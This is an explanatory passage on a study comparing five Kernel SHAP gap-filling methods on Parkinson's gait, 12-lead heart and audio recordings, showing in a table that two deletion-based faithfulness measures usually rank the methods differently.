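Two common deletion measures usually rank different methods first, even within one family of methods. After their tests with exact answers, Papillon and colleagues compared five ways of filling gaps for Kernel SHAP on three kinds of real recordings: movements of people with Parkinson's disease, 12-lead heart recordings and short clips of everyday sounds. Two networks, A and B, rated disease severity from the movements.

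The faithfulness correlation hides many different sets of players and correlates the sum of their scores with the drop in the prediction. The average drop removes players from the highest score down and averages the fall along the way. The table lists the fill-in method that scored highest on each:

| Data and players | Best by correlation | Best by average drop |
|---|---|---|
| Gait, network A, windows | KS-Marginal (0.96) | KS-Mean (0.29) |
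| Gait, network B, windows | KS-Marginal (0.95) | KS-Mean (0.35) |
| Gait, network A, joints | KS-Zero (0.91) | KS-Mean (0.18) |
| Gait, network B, joints | KS-Marginal (0.56) | KS-Zero (0.43) |
| Heart, windows | KS-Marginal (0.91) | KS-VAEAC (0.59) |
| Heart, leads | KS-Zero, KS-Mean (0.66) | KS-Flow (0.58) |
| Audio, windows | KS-Marginal (0.92) | KS-Marginal (0.88) |
| Audio, frequency bands | KS-VAEAC (0.87) | KS-Marginal (0.79) |

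The measures agree in only one of the eight rows. Some disagreements are slight, as on heart leads, where KS-Flow's correlation of 0.64 is almost as high as the best, 0.66. Others are large. On gait windows with network A, KS-Marginal has the best correlation, but its average drop is 0.12, less than half that of KS-Mean.

Kernel SHAP fits a sum of scores to the network's outputs, so the correlation is high when the outputs under a given fill-in behave like a sum, even if they barely change. The average drop instead measures how far the output moves when players are removed, whether or not their effects add up.

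Each method is also tested with its own fill-in, so the rows compare fill-ins as much as maps. KS-VAEAC's generative model barely reconstructs a hidden window, so its large drop on heart windows may come from the network reacting to poor reconstructions. Testing every map with every fill-in would separate the quality of the scores from the effect of the fill-in, but it would take about five times as much computation.
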